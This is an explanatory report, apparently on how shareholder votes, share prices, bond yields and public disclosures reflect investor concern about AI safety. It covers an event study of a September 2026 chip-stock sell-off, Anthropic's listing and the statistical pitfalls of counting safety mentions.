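A proposal at Alphabet or Meta can't pass if the founders oppose it. Both companies have a class of shares with ten votes each, held mostly by insiders. Glass Lewis reports that founders control 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet, although they own less than a fifth of either company's economic value. Alphabet also has a third class of shares with no votes, which makes up 45% of the total.

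Shareholders cast 1,511 million votes for the 2026 proposal on Alphabet's use of data and 10,807 million against it, with another 52 million abstaining. Alphabet counts abstentions in the total, so the proposal received 12.2% support (12.3% without them).

Alphabet doesn't publish results by class of share, so to estimate what other shareholders wanted, we assume that holders of the ten-vote Class B shares voted all 835.8 million of them and followed the board's advice to vote against. The "for" votes then stay the same in every row, and only the total changes.

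| How Class B shares count | Total votes, in millions | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Ten votes each, as in the official result | 12,370 | 12% |
| One vote each, like ordinary shares | 12,370 − 7,522 = 4,848 | 31% |
| No votes | 12,370 − 8,358 = 4,012 | 38% |

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* uses the last method and calls it conservative, but for a shareholder proposal the method gives an upper limit on support among shareholders outside Class B. That support was below 38% if some Class B holders didn't vote or voted in favour.

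The founders' votes therefore made support look much smaller than it was but didn't change the outcome. They had a larger effect on a proposal to give every share one vote, which won 31% and would have won about 96% without the Class B shares. Among the AI proposals, only the 2024 misinformation proposal at Meta seems to have had majority support from independent shareholders, if Open MIC's estimate is right.

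### Why support for AI proposals fell

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell by almost two-thirds in two years. The table compares that fall with other changes. Its figures for environmental and social proposals come from *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026). The last row, from *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026), shows how often Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), another proxy adviser, recommended voting for such proposals, excluding those from conservative groups.

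| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals of all kinds submitted | – | 951 | About 789 |
| Environmental and social proposals filed by mid-year | 605 | 482 | 275 |
| AI proposals submitted | 12 | 18 | 20 |
| Average support for AI proposals at the three companies | 21.4% | 9.8% | 7.6% |
| ISS support for environmental and social proposals | 55% | 13% | 18% |

Shareholders filed more AI proposals while environmental and social filings fell by 55%, so the people who file proposals haven't lost interest in AI. It is harder to tell whether other shareholders have, because average support covers only the proposals that reach a vote.

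Suppose investors file four AI proposals at a company, and the proposals would win 30%, 10%, 6% and 2% of the vote (invented figures), an average of 12%. If the company settles the most popular one privately or leaves it off the ballot, average support falls to 6%, even though no shareholder has changed their mind.

Something like this may have happened at Amazon. In 2025 it tried to exclude twelve proposals of all kinds. The SEC's staff agreed to only five exclusions, the proponents withdrew three proposals, and four went to a vote. In 2026, without the staff's review, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. Westcott reports that one of the seven was a new proposal on responsible AI. Amazon was unusual, though, since companies overall excluded 22% of proposals in 2026, down from 24% in 2025.

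Private settlements are harder to measure. Mishra thinks the SEC's withdrawal pushed proponents to negotiate with companies instead of filing publicly. However, proponents withdrew 54 of the 275 environmental and social proposals they filed in 2026 (20%), down from 132 of 482 (27%) a year earlier. If deals became more common, proponents must have reached most of them before filing, and those deals seldom leave a public record.

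Unpopular new proposals can also pull down the average. The Amazon workers' council proposal won 0.001% of the vote, which is too low for an ordinary ballot result. Someone probably raised it at the meeting, after most shareholders had already voted. If the 7.6% average covers ten proposals, leaving that one out raises it to 8.4%.

Comparing the same proposal in consecutive years avoids most of these problems. Between 2025 and 2026, support for the data proposal barely changed at Alphabet and rose slightly at Meta. Support for the climate proposal fell at Amazon, but Westcott found that average support for such proposals across the three companies was 10.5% in 2025 and 10.9% in 2026. So the latest fall in the average seems to come mostly from a change in which proposals reached a vote.

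The larger fall, from 21.4% to 9.8%, happened before the SEC's staff stopped reviewing companies' requests to exclude proposals. New SEC guidance in February 2025 had already made exclusion easier, so the mix of proposals put to a vote may have changed that year too. But some of the fall was probably real. Independent support for the misinformation proposal at Alphabet, estimated in a similar way to the figures above, dropped from 45.7% in 2024 to about 29% in 2026. The two proposals weren't identical, though, and ISS opposed the later one.

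ISS's change of approach could explain much of this, because some fund managers routinely follow its recommendations. Large investors had also become more cautious. Zepralka and colleagues describe another SEC change, in February 2025, that suggested big shareholders might face stricter disclosure rules if they pressed managers too hard. *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026) reports that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the largest fund managers, had pulled back from supporting environmental and social proposals. This evidence shows that fewer investors were willing to vote against a board over AI, but not that they had become less worried about it.

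### What proxy advisers and large investors expect

Glass Lewis says investors increasingly expect boards to set up an internal framework for overseeing AI. It also thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. That reluctance would explain why the Alphabet oversight proposal won only 3.7% of the vote. Alphabet opposed the proposal, citing the risk and compliance committee it had created in October 2025. Glass Lewis suggests investors may also have worried about overloading the audit committee.

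ISS makes similar distinctions. In 2026 it backed the data proposals at Alphabet and Meta and opposed the ones on misinformation and board oversight. The data proposals came from a conservative group and the others from groups on the left. ISS may have preferred the data proposals because misusing data creates an obvious legal risk for the company. Its choices show little about how it would treat a request concerning loss of control, which investors haven't yet put to a vote at these companies.

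In December 2025 President Trump accused proxy advisers of promoting "radical politically-motivated agendas" and ordered the SEC to review its rules on them. Several states have passed laws that would make advisers justify recommendations against management, although courts have blocked some of these. This pressure gives advisers good reason to avoid backing contentious proposals, whatever their staff think about AI.

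### Pressure outside the vote

Proposals can have an effect without passing. In 2024 the AFL-CIO ended its campaigns at Comcast and some other companies after they agreed to disclose more about their use of AI. Microsoft published its first report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after the misinformation proposal received 21% of the vote, though it may have planned the report anyway, given its 2023 promises to the White House. The report didn't assess the risks that Open MIC and its partners had asked about, so they filed the proposal again that July.

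Companies don't always negotiate with shareholders. Open MIC's *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2023) says that neither Amazon nor Alphabet contacted the group about any of the proposals it supported that year. But ignoring shareholders can be expensive. Meta spent years resisting activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The low votes on AI are therefore poor evidence that the risks are small, even the risks to shareholders.

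SOC Investment Group has also tried to influence AI companies before they go public. In October 2026 it urged Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley to postpone Anthropic's share sale, which the banks were handling, and in November it urged prospective investors to be cautious. It criticized Anthropic's operations and governance.

Shareholders will have little more power after Anthropic goes public. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the co-founders will have a majority of the votes on shareholder proposals in general. They can therefore block investors' proposals to spend more on safety as easily as proposals to spend less.

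## How do share prices respond to safety warnings?

Shareholders who can't outvote a company's founders can still sell their shares. Prices react to news within minutes, and traders who misjudge it lose money, so a price change can be a better guide to investors' views than a vote or a survey answer. But prices respond to many things at once, so estimating how much of a change came from a safety warning takes some work.

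### How an event study works

Economists usually make that estimate with an event study, which has four steps:

1. Choose the day on which investors learned the news.
2. Use several months of earlier prices to estimate how the share normally moves with the market.
3. Subtract that normal return from the share's actual return on the chosen day.
4. Test whether the remainder is large compared with the share's ordinary ups and downs.

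The remainder is the abnormal return, the part of a share's price change that the movement of the whole market does not explain:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return on the day and M is the market's. β is the share's sensitivity to the market, and α is its typical return when the market is flat, which is usually close to zero. If a share with a β of 2 and an α of 0 falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1%, its normal return is −2% and its abnormal return is −1%.

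To test an abnormal return, the researcher divides it by the standard deviation of the share's earlier abnormal returns, which measures their typical size. By chance alone, the result would be above 2 or below −2 on only about one day in twenty.

It is hard to choose which day's share prices to study because safety warnings rarely come as a complete surprise. Amodei published his call for slower AI development on Saturday 12 September 2026, so investors could first react to it on Monday 14 September. But the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned the week before, saying that people building AI believed it could kill everyone within the decade. Over the weekend, Altman and Musk supported Amodei, and Altman also postponed OpenAI's share sale. Monday's price changes therefore reflect several pieces of news and exclude the effect of any earlier selling caused by Coxon's warning.

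### The sell-off of 14 September 2026

Many accounts of that Monday use figures from the first minutes of trading. The early figures below come from Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026), which describes the market at 9:45 in New York, and The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm*. The closing figures come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026), The Wall Street Journal's *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown, but Wall Street Keeps on Buying*, and Jeong's *AI 속도조절론에 뉴욕증시 희비 갈려⋯반도체 ↓ 보안주 ↑* (2026).

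| | Early or lowest figure | Close |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (500 large US companies) | −0.64% | −0.48% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.02% | −0.56% |
| Technology companies in the S&P 500 | −0.5% | −1.67% |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index (chip companies) | about −6% | −5.86% |
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | −13.2% | −10.7% |
| Meta | down more than 1.4% in one report, up about 2% in the other | at least +2% |

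The early reports exaggerated the fall in the main indexes and understated the fall in technology companies' shares. The Straits Times reported that Meta's shares were falling, while Reuters reported that they were rising. Reports of closing prices can also be wrong. STL.News' *Stock Market Today, Monday, September 14, 2026* (2026) put the S&P 500's final loss at 0.78%, which none of the other closing reports supports.

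Assuming a β of 1.8 and an α of zero, the chip index's normal return is 1.8 × −0.48% = −0.86%, and its abnormal return is −5.86 + 0.86 = −5.0 percentage points. The choice of β matters little because the whole market fell only 0.48%. A β of 1.2 gives −5.3 points, and a β of 2.4 gives −4.7.

However, the calculation subtracts a little too much, because the weekend's news caused part of the market's loss. Nvidia is so large that its 3.4% fall pulled the S&P 500 down more than any other share did. More companies in the index rose than fell, so without its chip companies the index might not have fallen at all.

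Whether −5.0 points is unusual depends on how much the index normally moves. An assumed standard deviation of 1.5 points in its abnormal returns gives a test statistic of −3.3, which would be hard to attribute to chance. An assumed standard deviation of 2.5 points gives −2.0, which is borderline. The higher figure is plausible because chip shares were very volatile in 2026. The index lost 6.3% on 1 July, just after a record quarter, according to Axios' *Why AI and semiconductor stocks stumbled* (2026), and later that month it was a fifth below its June peak.

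It was also down 6% at one point on 18 August, the day OpenAI announced that it had paused some training. That may be a coincidence, which a second event study could test if the researcher knew the hour of the announcement.

### What else moved, and what happened next

Investors had plenty of other news that Monday. Saudi Arabia had shut an important oil pipeline, and Brent crude neared $110 a barrel before settling at $105.68. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time since 2023. Traders saw a 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates two days later, according to The Business Times' *US stocks*.

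Subtracting the market's return removes much, but not all, of the effect of such news, because higher interest rates tend to hurt fast-growing companies most. But higher rates don't explain the pattern well, because many software shares rose sharply even though software companies are also sensitive to rates. Oil prices may explain more of the recovery during the day. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) credits falling oil prices with reducing the losses.

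The fall in chip shares didn't last. The index's later levels in the table are estimates based on two published levels. National Business Daily's *费城半导体指数跌6%，报11114.65点* (2026) gives the level early on 14 September, when the index was down 6%, and EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Gains 1.61% After Weekly Loss Exceeded 11%* (2026) gives the level for 19 October.

| Close on | Chip index | Compared with 11 September |
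|---|---|---|
| 11 September | about 11,820 | – |
| 14 September | about 11,130 | −6% |
| 9 October | at least 12,500 | +6% |
| 16 October | about 11,140 | −6% |
| 19 October | 11,316 | −4% |

Within four weeks the index had recovered the loss and gained about 6% more. It then fell by over 11% in a week, which EconoTimes links to the cost of financing AI. Event studies usually cover only a few days because longer periods include more unrelated news. For example, someone who compared only 11 September with 16 October might conclude that Amodei's warning had done lasting damage.

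The recovery could mean investors overreacted, or that they came to doubt any slowdown would happen. Many had doubted it from the start. Deutsche Bank told clients it was hard to imagine companies voluntarily holding back while rivals pushed ahead. Giuseppe Sette of the analytics firm Reflexivity called any fall in AI shares a buying opportunity.

### Danger, spending or regulation?

A fall in chip shares doesn't show what sellers were afraid of, but the other winners and losers narrow it down.

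| Group | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| Chip designers and equipment makers | Nvidia −3.4%; Arm, Marvell and Applied Materials −7% to −10% |
| Other hardware suppliers | Corning, Teradyne and Coherent at least −12% |
| Large buyers of chips | Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at least +2% |
| Software | Autodesk +7.8%, Intuit +5.5%, Adobe +5.3% |
| Cybersecurity | CrowdStrike +13.9%, Palo Alto Networks +13.1%, Fortinet +9.0% |

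Shares did not fall broadly and money did not move into traditional refuges, as would be expected if investors had started to fear a catastrophe that would hurt everyone. In *كيف ينبغي للمستثمرين التحوط لمواجهة «كارثة الروبوتات»؟*, the columnist Katie Martin noted that government bonds stayed weak and gold was steady. Martin found that fund managers saw the warnings as a strange kind of marketing or an excuse to buy time. They also had a career reason to stay invested, since selling shares for fear of AI could leave them holding bonds that lost value because of government deficits.

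Lower spending on chips fits the share price moves much better. A slowdown would cost Nvidia sales, but it would save money for Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, which buy the chips and have other profitable businesses. It would also give software companies more time before AI products competed with theirs. In *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*, Adam Crisafulli of the advisory firm Vital Knowledge told CBS News that "pick and shovel" companies, which supply AI infrastructure, were suffering most. A fund of software shares beat a fund of chip shares by 10.7 percentage points, the widest one-day gap on record.

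A modest change in beliefs would be enough to explain the loss. If a real slowdown would halve the value of chip companies, and investors raised the probability of one by ten percentage points, chip shares would fall by about 5%. Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS held roughly this view. He called the debate a significant new risk for chipmakers but doubted that development would slow much. The Wall Street Journal also suspected that investors were taking profits, because the chip index was still up 84% over the year and the warnings gave them a reason to sell.

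The delay to OpenAI's listing explains SoftBank's loss more specifically, because SoftBank and OpenAI's other investors would have to wait longer to turn their stakes into cash.

Regulation is harder to rule out as an explanation. If investors had expected rules that imposed heavy costs on AI products, shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta should have fallen, but they rose. President Trump had also dismissed the idea of slowing down. But a rule that only limited the training of new models would reduce chip purchases in the same way as a voluntary agreement, so share prices don't show which of the two investors expected.

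The rise in cybersecurity shares is the best evidence that investors took some kind of danger seriously. Amodei had warned that AI agents could become capable of taking over the internet, and companies that expect more attacks buy more protection. These gains also lasted longer than some others. Asianet Newsable's *CRWD, PANW Stocks Extend AI-Fueled Rally As Cybersecurity Bets Outpace Software* reports that CrowdStrike rose another 3.4% on Tuesday, while Adobe, Intuit and Salesforce fell by 1.5% to 3%. The same outlet's *CRWD, PANW, OKTA Stocks Have Doubled This Year* (2026) reports that by 30 October CrowdStrike was up 114% for the year, compared with about 11% for the Nasdaq 100.

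Even so, investors were buying a business opportunity. The bank Evercore ISI expected demand for security and monitoring to continue even if AI development slowed, so investors could buy CrowdStrike shares without believing Amodei was right. They were also betting that customers would survive attacks and pay to prevent them.

### Ten years of news about AI risk

Shen looked at ten years of news, rather than the single piece an event study covers, and asked whether investors earn higher returns for holding shares that are sensitive to news about AI risk in the broad sense. If they do, the risk is what economists call "priced", meaning that investors demand extra returns for bearing it.

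Shen started with 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained at least one term for AI and one word for risk or uncertainty. These made up 0.31% of the newspaper's articles in 2016 and 7.70% in 2025. Shen then turned them into factors, meaning daily numbers that the returns of many different shares might follow:

1. A statistical model sorted words that tend to appear together into 18 topics and described each article as a mixture of them.
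2. Shen reviewed the 20 most typical articles for each topic and dropped four topics that had little to do with harm from AI.
3. A program compared the main words of each remaining topic with definitions of 24 kinds of AI risk, grouped into seven domains, and gave the topic a weight for each domain it resembled.
4. Shen added up these weights over all the articles published on each day.

For example, one topic dealt with elections, politics and AI regulation, and 36% of its weight went to the misinformation domain. An article half about this topic added 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 to the day's misinformation factor.

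Investors can react only to what they didn't expect, so Shen used the part of each factor that its recent values couldn't predict. Shen then estimated how strongly each share responded to these surprises, sorted the shares into five groups by their response and compared the groups' returns in the following month.

Only the misinformation factor had a reliable effect on share returns. The shares most sensitive to it earned 0.49 to 0.57 percentage points a month more than the least sensitive, after adjustment for standard influences such as company size. A second method gave a positive and statistically significant result in all 30 versions that Shen tried, and the result also held before ChatGPT came out. Shen found no reliable effect for privacy, malicious use, or social and environmental harm.

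The name "misinformation" is misleading, because the factor draws on a single topic and its highest points mostly coincide with policy news, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, an American executive order and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen therefore interprets a rise in the factor as a sign that AI policy has become clearer. On this interpretation, shares sensitive to the factor do well when the rules are clear and badly when they aren't, so investors want a higher return for holding them.

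That is plausible, but news of a law can also create uncertainty about what it will require, and the factor counts both kinds of story in the same way. Another reason for caution is that the sensitive shares were barely more exposed to the news than the others while they were earning the extra return. When Shen sorted the shares, the top and bottom groups differed in sensitivity by 0.0915. In the following month, when they earned that return, the difference was 0.0044, about 95% smaller.

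The study doesn't test whether investors price AI safety concerns in the narrow sense. None of the 14 topics resembled the domain for AI system safety closely enough to receive any weight, so Shen had no factor to test. The newspaper covered the subject, and one article in the sample reports a leading researcher's fear of human extinction. But the model didn't produce a separate topic for such articles, perhaps because there were too few or because they shared most of their vocabulary with other AI news.

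### Anthropic's first day of trading

Investors were keen to buy Anthropic's shares even though its prospectus had warned them about extinction. The company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each but sold 980 million at $83, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026).

Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion, and investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available. On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The closing price valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion, counting shares that employees and others could still acquire.

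These figures show that the warnings did not put off enough buyers to make the sale fail, but they don't show how the warnings affected the price. An event study estimates a normal return from earlier prices, which a newly listed company doesn't have. New shares also often rise on their first day because banks tend to set the offer price low. Investors who expect to receive only part of their order often ask for more shares than they want.

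The price also reflects the views of a fairly small group. The shares sold made up only about 5% of the company on the same count, so investors worried about Anthropic could stay away without affecting the price much, as long as enough others wanted to buy.

The changes in investors' valuations before the sale are more informative. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) describes how they fell:

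- In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion.
- After the company briefed them on its finances later that month, they lowered the figure to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion.
- After the Nasdaq 100 dropped 6.4% on 5 November, they discussed $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion.

Both reductions followed financial news. The account doesn't link either of them to the safety warnings, which were public by October.

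Anthropic raised another $26 billion privately from companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon. Their investment is weak evidence of their views on safety, because several of them sell computing power or chips to Anthropic and may get much of the money back as revenue.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares fell 13% between the opening and the close. Reuters attributed the fall to buyers cashing in early gains, although investors who believed Amodei's promise might have expected lower profits.

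Some investors saw the danger as a reason to buy. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, reported the view that governments and companies would have to spend money on AI to defend themselves against it. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said attention to the risks was "what you want" for a company marketing a share sale. Other investors feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic, leaving existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said investors did not care about an AI apocalypse.

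### Why extinction is hard to price

Investors could believe that AI might kill everyone and still have no reason to sell shares in AI companies, because extinction would make every investment equally worthless. If the chance of extinction next year is 10%, an investor choosing between a share in an AI company and a government bond should compare them only in the 90% of cases where humanity survives.

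Betting on extinction doesn't work, because nobody would be left to collect. The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who expect a catastrophe to back their prediction with trades, since prices should reflect investors' fear before the disaster happens. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* accepts that this works for milder dangers. Someone who expects more hacking can buy cybersecurity shares, or buy protection against vulnerable banks defaulting. For an extreme danger, such a trade pays off only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to sell.

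Insurers have trouble covering even lesser harms from advanced AI because they set premiums from records of past losses, and few relevant records exist. An American organisation that drafts standard insurance policies has issued a template that excludes many claims for damage from generative AI.

### The interest-rate argument

In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024), however, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if people expect AI either to kill them or to make them much richer. People who think they may soon die have less reason to save. So do people who expect to be rich soon, and they would also like to borrow against their future income. In both cases, borrowers must offer higher interest rates to attract savings.

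A standard formula puts the two effects together:

real interest rate = ρ + p + θ × g

Here ρ is people's impatience, p is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the expected yearly growth in people's spending. θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. In this invented example, ρ is 1% and θ is 1.

| What people expect | Calculation | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
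| Ordinary growth of 2% a year, no extinction risk | 1 + 0 + 2 | 3% |
| The same growth, with a 10% chance of extinction within ten years | 1 + 1 + 2 | 4% |
| Growth of 10% a year because of AI, no extinction risk | 1 + 0 + 10 | 11% |

Rates in the early 2020s were far from those in the last row, so Chow and colleagues concluded that bond markets did not expect AI to transform the world soon. An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) draws the same conclusion. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) gives another reason for rates to rise in advance. If wealth determined who controlled AI, people would compete to own wealth before AI arrived.

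Interest rates may not reveal what investors believe about AI, for several reasons. People who are unsure whether AI will make them rich or take their jobs may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. The gains from AI might also go to a few shareholders, leaving most savers no richer. And the people who expect a catastrophe may be too few to affect rates. In principle they could benefit from borrowing heavily and spending the money while they can, but lenders limit how much anyone can borrow, and borrowers who turned out to be wrong would be left with the debt.

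*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines how American bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If new models had made investors expect faster growth or a greater danger of extinction, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the theory, this drop implies that investors expected slower growth or thought extreme outcomes had become less likely. But the study covers few releases, and other news also moved bonds in those weeks.

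The September 2026 warnings had little visible effect on bonds. The ten-year yield was 4.96% late on Friday 11 September and 4.98% at the end of Monday. Bond investors were probably thinking about other things. GlobalCapital's *If you thought AI was frightening* told them to worry first about inflation and government borrowing. A less likely explanation is that opposing effects cancelled out, because a greater fear of extinction should raise yields while slower growth should lower them.

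Those pressures also make it hard to test the argument against the high yields of 2026. The ten-year yield had risen by about one percentage point since the war with Iran began in February, and analysts attributed the increase mainly to oil prices, inflation and debt. In the invented example, a 10% chance of extinction within ten years also adds about one point. Investors could therefore come to fear extinction that much without anyone being able to distinguish the effect on yields from that of an oil shock.

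## Why is it hard to infer a change from public reporting?

Bond yields are hard to interpret because they respond to inflation and debt as well as to fears about AI. Public statements are just as hard to interpret because investors and companies choose what to publish, reporters choose whom to quote, and researchers choose what to count. Any of these choices can change while concern about AI stays the same.

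### One word for several dangers

"AI safety" covers everything from biased hiring software to human extinction, so use of the phrase can rise while interest in one of its meanings falls. For example, if an analyst searched the speeches of the same 50 investors in two different years, the phrase could appear more often in the second year even if the investors had become less interested in extinction risk.

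| What the speaker meant by "safety" | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control or catastrophic misuse | 40 | 30 |
| Bias and offensive content | 35 | 90 |
| Security of customers' data | 25 | 180 |
| All mentions | 100 | 300 |

The count triples, but mentions of AI safety concerns in the narrow sense fall by a quarter.

Real counts have the same weakness. Shen checked which Wall Street Journal articles actually discussed harm from AI, and counted both an article about a leading researcher's fear of human extinction and one about a Hollywood actors' strike. The strike article qualified because one paragraph dealt with AI replacing writers and copying performers. This was reasonable because Shen wanted to measure AI risk in the broad sense, but it makes the total a poor measure of fear of catastrophe.

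Reading each passage and recording which harm it describes would solve much of the problem. Some statements will stay ambiguous, because people often use "responsible AI" and "safe AI" without having a particular harm in mind. Those statements need a category of their own, since readers who have to guess may record the harm they expect to find.

### More coverage of the same worry

The share of Wall Street Journal articles that Shen's search identified as being about AI risk rose about 25-fold, from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. AI also became a much bigger business in those years, so reporters had more reason to ask investors about it. Suppose one investor in ten worries about losing control of AI in both years. If reporters interview 20 investors in 2016 and 500 in 2025, they will find about two worried investors in 2016 and about 50 in 2025. The archive will then contain about 25 times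 as many quotations from worried investors for 2025 as for 2016, although the share of investors who worry is the same.

Shen's search also picked up articles that had nothing to do with AI risk, because the AI term and the risk word it required didn't have to concern the same thing. One article about Harvard's endowment matched because it described government threats to universities and mentioned AI in passing. Such false matches become more common as more articles mention AI.

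Of the 360 articles Shen reviewed, 165 (46%) substantively discussed harm from AI. The sample wasn't random, so it can't be used to correct the 7.70% precisely. But even if only 46% of the articles from 2025 were relevant and all of those from 2016 were, coverage would still have grown about 11-fold.

A partial remedy is to measure worried statements as a share of everything investors say about AI. The same method helps with company documents, which also get longer. Jaworski and Sutton cite a 2017 study that found American 10-Ks had been growing longer and more repetitive.

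But dividing by length can cause errors too. *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell* (Li, Trencher and Asuka, 2022) counted climate and energy terms in the four oil companies' annual reports and divided by the number of words. ExxonMobil's reports were summaries for every year except 2020, and the terms made up a larger share of the text in summaries. Its score dropped sharply in 2020, mainly because that year's report was a full one.

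### Who speaks and who stays silent

An investor who calls AI a hoax or an apocalypse is more quotable than one who thinks it is moderately risky, so press coverage can make investors seem more divided than they are.

A survey that mostly attracts interested people can be badly wrong. Suppose it invites 1,000 investors, 300 of whom think responsible AI pays. If 10% of those 300 reply but only 2% of the other 700 do, the sample will have 30 supporters and 14 others. The survey will then show 68% support when the true figure is 30%.

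In the Reframe Venture survey, 73% of venture investors said responsible AI helps companies succeed. Investors who care about responsible AI may have been more likely to reply, though the response rates are unknown. In Fehlinger's announcement, the survey's research lead noted that the sample included investors from some of the world's largest venture firms. That wouldn't remove the bias, since the person who replies from a large firm may be the one who cares most. A larger sample recruited in the same way would reduce the margin of error but not the bias.

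Choosing names at random from a list of funds and following up with those that don't reply would help. Repeating a biased survey can also reveal a change, but only if the bias stays the same. In the example, if the response rate among the 700 doubled to 4%, measured support would fall from 68% to 52% even if no one had changed their mind.

People who have left an AI company can criticize it with less risk than current staff, who could lose their jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, had already left OpenAI when he gave the best-known count of its safety staff. When the most worried employees resign, public criticism can therefore increase while the average level of concern inside the company falls. Anonymous surveys of current employees would be a better guide to that concern, if companies allowed them.

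Much engagement leaves no public record. A venture capitalist can question a founder about safety at a board meeting, and a fund manager can raise it with a chief executive over lunch. Confidentiality agreements may stop either side from discussing these conversations later. Private companies don't file 10-Ks, so Anthropic, founded in 2021, had no public risk factors until the autumn of 2026. A chart of its disclosures would show a huge jump that year because of its share sale, not because it had just become concerned about safety.

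Researchers can at least avoid assuming that whatever went unreported didn't happen. In *Measuring climate credibility?*, Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri (2026) didn't assume that a company hadn't borrowed when they found no match for it in a database of bank loans. Similarly, if a fund has published no views on AI, researchers should treat its views as unknown rather than assume it is unconcerned. If its old letters become public in a lawsuit, researchers should date them by when the fund wrote them.

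### New companies and borrowed wording

A trend can also appear because the sample has changed. In 2025, 57.8% of London's Main Market reports mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4% of AIM reports. If the Main Market's share of a sample of these reports rose from half to four-fifths, the overall share mentioning AI risk would rise from 32% to 48%, even if no company changed what it disclosed.

Jaworski and Sutton's sample grew from 739 companies in 2020 to 1,032 in 2024, then fell to 884 in 2025. The number of documents per company also rose from about 1.4 to 1.8 between 2020 and 2025. But these changes are unlikely to explain the main trend, because the share of reports mentioning AI risk tripled between 2023 and 2024, when the number of companies barely changed.

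Following the same companies over time is the best remedy, and it can change the result a great deal. Chortareas and colleagues tested whether companies got less of their debt from banks when their emissions had grown quickly relative to how much they had talked about climate change. When they compared companies within an industry, they found a clear link, with a coefficient of −0.096. When they used the same observations to compare each company only with itself in other years, the coefficient shrank to −0.018, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

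Most of the original link therefore came from lasting differences between companies. The same could be true of a finding that the AI companies that talk most about safety also spend most on it. The finding could reflect a difference between Anthropic and Meta, for example, and would not show whether either company had changed.

Imitation also makes counts misleading. Law firms advise many clients, and once several companies have warned of a risk, leaving it out looks dangerous to the rest. If 100 companies copy a paragraph that one company's lawyers wrote, a count shows 100 concerned companies, although perhaps only one has thought about the problem.

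Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025), in *Discourse vs emissions*, classified the climate disclosures of 828 US companies and found similar styles across industries and company sizes, which they interpreted as imitation. But they used only one report per company, so they couldn't tell which company wrote something first. Their categories may also have made companies look more alike than they were. A report counted as showing commitment if more than 40% of its climate paragraphs mentioned a commitment, so a report with 41% got the same label as one with 90%.

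Researchers could compare each warning with earlier filings, by the same company and by others, and count only new wording. Jaworski and Sutton cite earlier work that used year-to-year changes in a company's text to measure how much new information it contained. Counting new wording isn't a perfect test of concern either, because a company may copy a warning that it agrees with.

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

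Researchers who use software to sort thousands of reports also have to allow for its mistakes. Jaworski and Sutton's language model, which had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.97 in their test, found AI risk in 41.2% of the British reports published in 2025. A simple correction is:

corrected share = observed share × precision ÷ recall = 41.2% × 0.82 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 35%

Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the cases that the model missed.

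The result is only a rough guide, because the error rates apply to passages and the 41.2% applies to whole reports, which are counted if they contain even one labelled passage. If the model's mistakes were independent, a report with one labelled passage would have an 18% chance of being counted wrongly. The chance would be about 3% with two labelled passages and under 1% with three. So if most of the counted reports contain several labelled passages, the true share is closer to 41% than to 35%.

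But a report that discusses AI at length also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. In the test, the model wrongly labelled about 6% of the passages that didn't describe a risk. If mistakes are again assumed to be independent, a report with five such passages would have a 27% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.94⁵), and a report with nine would have a 43% chance.

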